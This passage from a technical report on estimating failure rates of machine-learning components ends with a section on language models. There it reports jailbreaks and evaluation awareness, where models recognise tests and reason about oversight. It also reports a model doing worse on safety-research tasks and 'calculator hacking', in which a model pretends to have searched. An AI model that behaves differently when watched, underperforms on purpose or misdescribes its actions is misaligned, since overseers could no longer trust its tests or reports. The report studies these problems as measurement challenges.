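On ordinary photographs, the copies differed no more than chance would explain. On pixelated images, the spread among the ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large, so one copy could easily be right 15% of the time and another 24%. Scores on ordinary photographs had little correlation with scores on damaged images, so they did not help to pick the better copy. Scores for different kinds of damage also had little correlation with each other.

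D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. The training data leave several rules equally plausible, and chance determines which one each network learns. Misleading training data cause a different, more familiar problem. If every photograph of a boat also contained water, all the networks might learn to look for water and fail on a boat in a garage.

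Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease showed the same pattern. They behaved alike on images from the four camera types in the training data but differed more from one another on images from a fifth type. The evidence from ten skin-disease networks was weaker. The networks differed by more than chance would readily explain on only one of four skin types, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

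Under familiar conditions, a failure probability measured on one trained network is roughly right for others trained with the same recipe, because they score almost the same. Under unfamiliar conditions, it applies only to the network that was tested. On pixelated images, two ResNet-50 networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds would differ by more than 5 percentage points about 14% of the time, so a gap of that size between one convolutional network and one transformer may only reflect their seeds. Comparing the recipes requires testing several networks trained with each.

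A developer's record with earlier products can support confidence in a new one, but only if the products are similar. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that similarity is often hard to show for software. Copies of a component that differ only in their random seed are more alike than almost any conventional software products, but many copies are needed. If all 50 copies tested meet a requirement, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next copy misses it is still about 6%.

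A developer who trains many copies may also be tempted to submit the one that tested best. Suppose a developer trains 50 networks, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and tests each on its own 30,000 images. Any one network has only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If the developer submits that network, its clean record is very weak evidence of its reliability. A fair test would run the chosen network on new images.

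### When there is no correct answer to compare with

A component that learns by reinforcement learning has no labeled examples. It is a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. Nobody can mark a single steering command right or wrong, because a sharp turn may cause one accident and prevent another. Failure is instead a property of the whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in a run. Let F(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ violates the requirement, for example by crossing the 2-meter limit at any moment, and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

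P(failure) = E[F(τ)]

where E is the average over starting positions, weather and any randomness in the policy itself. The unit is one run of a stated length. Runs with independently chosen starting conditions count as independent trials, so the 3/p rule applies to runs in the same way as to images.

Average reward is a poor substitute for this probability. Suppose policy A earns 100 points on a normal run but crashes once in 1,000 runs and loses 900 points when it does. Policy B drives more slowly, earns 98 points every time and never crashes. A has the higher average, about 99 against 98, so training that maximizes average reward would select it.

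As with the steering networks compared earlier, each policy leads the aircraft into different situations, so engineers have to run each new policy to estimate its failure rate.

Since most runs end safely, simple counting is slow. Multilevel splitting, the method that helped find rare misclassified images, also works for trajectories. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 taxi runs, and the aircraft drifts more than 1 meter from the centerline in 100 of them. They save the state of the simulator at each of those moments and start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random gusts. In 50 of these the drift reaches 1.5 meters. They repeat the process from there, and 20 of the next 1,000 runs reach 2 meters. The estimate is

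0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

or one failure in 10,000 runs. This took 3,000 runs, whereas ordinary simulation would need about 100,000 to produce ten failures.

The method relies on chance events after the restart, because if nothing in the simulator is random, every copy of a saved run ends the same way. The method can also overlook failures that aren't preceded by near misses, such as a sudden swerve at an odd shadow.

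### Test images that the network may have seen

Many components now start from a network that someone else trained on a very large dataset, a step called pretraining. All 30 copies of BiT started from the same network, trained on about 300 million images in the JFT-300M dataset, so any flaw in that network would carry over to all of them. Two suppliers who fine-tune the same pretrained network may therefore sell components that fail together, which makes one a poor backup for the other.

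Pretraining also makes it hard to know whether a test is independent. A collection of hundreds of millions of images may contain some of the test images, or near copies of them, and a network can do well on those from memory. If half of a 30,000-image test was in the training data, only 15,000 trials are new. With no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Near copies are harder to handle because someone has to decide how similar two images can be before the second no longer counts as new.

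Contaminating the test set with training data can reverse the ranking of two networks. In Dong and colleagues' study, the normally trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 1.9% of its training images and 8.5% of the test images. The adversarially trained network misclassified only 0.13% of its training images but 16.3% of the test images, so it was clearly worse on the test images. Over the entire collection, five-sixths of which is training data, the adversarially trained network, which memorized more, would appear slightly better, with an error of 2.8% compared with 3.0%.

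The safest remedy is to collect test images after the pretraining dataset is complete, preferably with the vehicle's own camera, and to keep them private. If the developer of the pretrained network won't disclose its data, a buyer has few other options.

### What evidence survives an update?

Developers retrain a component to fix a fault, add data or adapt it to a new place. This produces a new network, although much of the work done for the old one may still be useful.

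| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and operational profile | Still valid if the use of the system stays the same |
| Labeled test images | Reusable, unless developers trained on them or chose the update with them |
| Failure counts and operating record | Describe the old network only |
| Proofs about the network and conformal margins | Engineers must recompute them |
| Proofs about the controller | Still valid if the new network meets the accuracy they assume |

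The operating record is usually the most expensive item in the table. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much future operation such a record can support. Suppose an assessor starts out 92% confident that a system will never cause an accident. After any period without one, the assessor can be 95% confident that the system will get through another period five times as long. If the fleet grows at a constant rate, it will cover five times its past mileage in only about 1.45 times the past calendar time.

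For complex driving functions that rely on machine learning, where such strong confidence isn't expected, the paper suggests starting from a belief that accidents are merely very rare. For example, 80% confidence in a rate of at most 1 per 100 million kilometers would support 90% confidence for about three times the distance already driven. This approximation holds only for a small test fleet over a short time, and the argument would no longer hold after a single accident.

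All of these figures assume that the failure probability stays constant, so they hold only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. If each update resets the record to zero, a developer who updates every month never has more than a month of evidence. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the old record can count as if the new version had produced it, provided the developer can make a convincing case that the update did not reduce safety.

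Littlewood and colleagues examine what such a case is worth. Let p be the old system's failure probability per demand and c the confidence that the new system is no worse. If p is known and nobody has tested the new system, the expected failure probability of the new system is at most

cp + (1 − c)

If p is 0.001 and c is 90%, this is about 0.10, a hundred times the old rate. Most of that comes from the 10% doubt, because nothing rules out that the update made the system fail every time.

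A short test rules that out. The table gives the worst-case expected failure probability after a given number of demands without failure, for an assessor who is 99% confident that the old system's failure rate was at most 0.001.

| Belief about the update | 10 demands | 1,000 demands | 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence that it is no worse | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.00100 |
| Certainty that it is no worse | 0.0014 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
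| 90% confidence, and 50% confidence that the old system never fails | 0.0047 | 0.00036 | 0.00004 |

In the top two rows, the result never drops below 0.001, however long the test, because the assessor has claimed only that the old system's failure rate is at most 0.001 and that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, both rates are exactly 0.001. The result could fall lower if the assessor had some confidence that the old system is perfect, but that would be hard to defend for a perception network. A more realistic solution is to use a long operating record to estimate how likely each failure rate was for the old system, including rates well below 0.001.

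Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution of failure rates as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. An update might turn a poor network into a mediocre one that still fails too often but can pass a fairly long test. In one of their examples, the worst-case failure probability after 100,000 demands without failure is 2.6 in 100,000, while starting from the old distribution would give about 0.9 in 100,000.

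### How confident can anyone be that an update is no worse?

For conventional software, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a repair is more likely to help than to harm, so an assessor might cautiously set c at 50%. They warn that a more reliable part can still make the system worse if its specification is wrong. Bishop and colleagues are more doubtful about machine learning, where repeated repairs might just make the failure probability go up and down.

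Underspecification gives a reason for that doubt. If developers retrain with the same recipe and data but a new seed, the old and new networks are two draws from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the new one is at least as good is about 50% before any test. With c at 50%, the method gives a worst-case failure rate of about 0.0013 after 1,000 demands without failure, and most of the support for that figure comes from the test. To support a much lower failure rate, developers need better evidence about the update itself.

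A paired test is probably the best source of such evidence. If the old network alone fails on 30 images and the new one alone fails on 10, an assessor with no prior opinion can be about 99.9% confident that the new network is better. This holds only for the mix of conditions in the test, so the old record should carry over only for situations in which the new network does no worse. Salako and Muhammad cite later work that combines operation before a change with the data available after it, which are usually scarce just after a release.

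A component that learns online keeps training while in service, so every input may update it. If each of 100 updates independently has a 99% chance of not making the component worse, the chance that none of them does is 37%. It is also impossible to collect 30,000 trials of the same network if it changes after each trial.

Engineers can avoid this by letting a copy learn in the background while a fixed version controls the vehicle, and replacing the fixed version only after the copy has passed its tests. Each replacement is then ordinary retraining. Alternatively, the component can keep learning behind a conventional safeguard that doesn't change, such as a program that stops the aircraft near the runway's edge. Most of the evidence about the safeguard would remain valid, but a worse network would trigger it more often and in different situations, so engineers would still have to track how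 often it acts.

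## Can the same methods be applied to large language models?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It can also be a component, for example when an airline uses it to read maintenance reports. But much of what let engineers state a failure rate for the centerline network is missing for language models.

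The centerline network only receives images from one camera, whereas people can send a language model any text, so no list of situations can be complete. The operational profile also changes in response to the model's weaknesses, which doesn't happen with hazards like fog. Some users look for prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Once a jailbreak works, others copy it, and an input that was extremely rare can become common within days.

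Correct output is often undefined as well. A summary or a piece of advice has no true value to check against, unlike the distance to the centerline. Developers usually have another language model judge the answers, so the measured failure rate includes the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, the measured failure rate will be about 0.1% even for a model that never fails.

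One language model may be used in thousands of products, each with its own instructions, tools and users, so no single failure rate describes them all. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. The supplier may also update the model outside the product maker's control, which makes the old failure counts obsolete.

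Finally, a language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates. The centerline network either fails on a given image or doesn't, but a language model can give a safe answer to a prompt once and a harmful one the next time, so each prompt has its own failure probability.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

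| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would mark 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

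To measure these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity so that harmful answers became more likely, sampled answers from the altered model, and corrected for the change:

estimate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that answer. The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

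The probabilities depended heavily on wording. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million. Among 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, the highest estimate was 19%. The failure rate within a topic is therefore not even roughly constant, so a topic can't serve as a condition for a language model the way fog does for a camera.

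### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer might test 1,000 prompts before release, while users send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the small number to a larger one. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

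Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If ψₙ is the score that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. (The paper's final formula for ψₙ has the wrong sign for b, but this equation is correct.)

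Suppose 1 test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so a tenfold increase in prompts divides it by 1.5. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 prompts, bring it to about 1.8. The worst of those prompts is therefore forecast to produce the behavior about 1 time in 60, even though a developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would probably have seen nothing wrong.

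To test this, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information.

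The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but some were almost worthless, and a developer couldn't tell in advance which were which. The errors were much smaller, a factor of about 1.5, in a limited test that used sampled answers instead of a fixed sentence.

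Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and did not study users who adapt their prompts to the model. Angell and colleagues later combined their own estimates with this kind of forecast and found that it reliably predicted the worst case on unseen prompts. But they appear to have split the rewordings at random, rather than the original questions. With 25 rewordings per question and 30% of them in the test set, nearly every question would have had rewordings in both sets, which makes the prediction much easier.

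Estimates of extreme values can also mislead when data are scarce. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the tail index, which describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index for the toxicity of its answers by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. A standard check of how well the curve fitted the data had found no problem with the smaller samples.

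Safety training doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape, so a forecast may still underestimate the worst case.

### Outputs too rare to find

Some outputs are so rare that even a search may not find an input that causes them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem for a model M that always chooses the likeliest token. For inputs x drawn from a stated distribution D and a target token t, the task is to estimate

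Pr(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish tokens. By running about 4.3 billion inputs per case, they found tokens that the models produced with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then tested how well each method estimated these probabilities with only about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling.

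Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token and use importance sampling to correct for the search. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need to find such an input. It records the model's internal activity on 65,000 random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The estimate is valid only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

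For the four-layer model, the typical error was a factor of about 5 for the better search method, 7 for the other, and 9 for the decomposition. Guessing the same probability for every token gave a factor of 14. All these figures are optimistic because the researchers first rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those probabilities in practice.

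Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity and compared it with the earlier methods on the same tokens, without rescaling. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the decomposition on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more, the decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. The best method therefore depends on whether missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

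Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single token is an unrealistic target, since a developer could filter it out. The worrying outputs are long texts and sequences of actions. Their benchmark shows that it is possible in principle to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling, but the error of such estimates for a large model is unknown.

### Replaying real conversations

These estimates don't measure how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Measuring that requires a sample from the operational profile, which a company with many users has. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study covered four OpenAI releases and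 about 1.3 million conversations.

The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked mattered less than how realistic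 the test was.

Outsiders can use public conversations instead. With a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on the public conversations were correct about 64% of the time when judging which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. This method is weak, but it is one of the few ways to compare models from different companies on the same realistic prompts.

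Replaying conversations doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. By the failure-free bound, a million conversations without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism and offers a method for estimating rare events without access to a model's weights. It applies the method to extreme use of computing resources by 12 models.

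### Does the model behave the same way in tests?

Test results predict how a model will perform in deployment only if it behaves the same way in both settings. There is no reason to expect an image network to treat a test image differently, but a language model may detect from the prompt that it is being tested and respond differently.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. In tests for misaligned behavior, the model reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. The rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use, which strongly supports testing with real prompts.

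A model that recognizes a test may still behave normally in it. But if it behaves differently, most of the test results no longer show how it behaves in use. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of test prompts and never misbehaves on those. Then only 30 of 3,000 tests without a failure count as trials of its normal behavior, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in use is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the bound very slowly.

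The problem has grown with newer models. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than its predecessor to mention in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, and the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this weakened its test results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measure models' ability to tell tests from deployment alongside their behavior in simulated settings where they could sabotage safety research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse on matched tasks when researchers framed them as safety research.

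Tests can also miss failures because they are too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was built for long tasks and so had more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, OpenAI found kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and it paused access while it built new tests and monitoring.

### What certificates for language models cover

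Certificates for image networks usually cover small changes to an image. For language models, researchers have mostly certified the probability of a harmful answer, either to one prompt or across a defined set of prompts.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) deals with one prompt at a time. A model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the method first explores the branches most likely to lead to harm. The main result is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, which holds even when such answers are extremely rare. If the bound is 1 in 10,000, the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt at least that often. Because it is a lower bound, it can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

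A range with both limits is more informative. Suppose a program has found safe answers with a total probability of 0.90 and harmful ones with a total of 0.02. The chance of harm is then between 0.02 and 0.10, whatever the unexplored answers contain. Such ranges can be very wide. In *Lumos* (2025), the certified chance that a small Llama model responds safely to one prompt was between 60% and 100% with jailbreaks, and between 21% and 100% without them. The first range lies entirely within the second, so the true chance could be higher in either case, and these results don't establish that jailbreaks made the model safer.

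*BEAVER* (2025) extends bounds for single prompts to a distribution of prompts. It draws a random sample, uses the bounds to decide whether each prompt is risky for the model, and calculates a confidence limit on the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. In a privacy test of five models, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for each model, with 95% confidence. The test paired ordinary requests with hostile instructions and weighted every pairing equally, so the 42% is not an estimate of how often real users would cause a leak.

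Developers can also certify a judge, which is a model that checks another model's answers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the judge's error. The bound holds only while the answering model's weights, its instructions, its method of choosing tokens and the distribution of prompts stay the same. A developer can keep the first three fixed, but not the distribution of prompts, since users decide what to ask. If a new jailbreak spreads, the certificate no longer applies, and a developer could not tell this from the certificate.

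### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious guarantee, about an AI system's effects on the world instead of the text it produces. This requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions could affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. ARIA, a British research agency, has funded work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI program.

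Suppose a language model plans routes for taxiing aircraft. The world model would describe the taxiways and how aircraft move, the specification might forbid aircraft from entering an occupied runway, and the verifier would check each plan before anyone carried it out. The check wouldn't depend on how the language model produced the plan or whether it detected that it was being tested.

The main objection is that people can't build a good enough world model for most uses of AI. The proposal requires a model of all potential future effects that matter to the specification. For a chatbot that answers questions about chemistry, these effects include what readers might do with the answers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such models in its research agenda, but says they "remain challenging to construct".

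*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or prediction can lead to unsafe decisions. Planning makes this worse, because a system that searches thousands of plans for the one with the best predicted outcome tends to find plans whose outcomes the world model predicts incorrectly.

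Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that the world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification, and it can be conservative, allowing for more effects than will actually occur. A model of aircraft on taxiways could assume that any aircraft might brake late, without predicting which one will. As a result, the verifier will also reject some safe plans. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic about learned world models, citing research in which the error from simplifying the world was measurable, so a verifier could allow for it.

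But a measured error applies only to the conditions where it was measured. As with other safety arguments, even a small doubt about the world model can outweigh a very low proved risk. The approach therefore seems promising for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, such as taxiing, where engineers already use similar proofs for controllers. For open-ended conversation, the objection seems right for now.

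### Numbers in safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones available, have begun to write safety cases. Many of these rest on an inability argument, which claims that a model can't cause a certain kind of harm. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) applied the Assurance 2.0 method to an argument that a model could not meaningfully help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so helped improve the argument.

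To make confidence estimates easier to reproduce, researchers have had language models estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims using the Delphi method, in which several experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. The process is transparent and repeatable, but copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so close agreement between them would be weak evidence that the estimate is right.

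Many safety cases claim that a system is no worse than some baseline, rather than giving absolute probabilities. Lee and colleagues explain that this is common where no stable standard of correctness exists, and that the baseline is often a human process or an older system that nobody certified. Such comparisons are easier to support than a failure rate, and a paired test on the same prompts can supply the evidence. But small increases in the failure rate can add up if each model is compared only with the one before it. If a developer accepts up to 10% more harmful answers with each release, ten releases could raise the rate to 2.6 times the original even if every release passes its comparison.

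Lee and colleagues recommend updating the safety case as new test results and operating data arrive. The replay method suits this because anyone with access to the data can check its predictions within weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish the predicted rates before a release and the actual rates afterward. For frequent kinds of misbehavior, this would create a track record, which confidence scores for other safety arguments have so far lacked.
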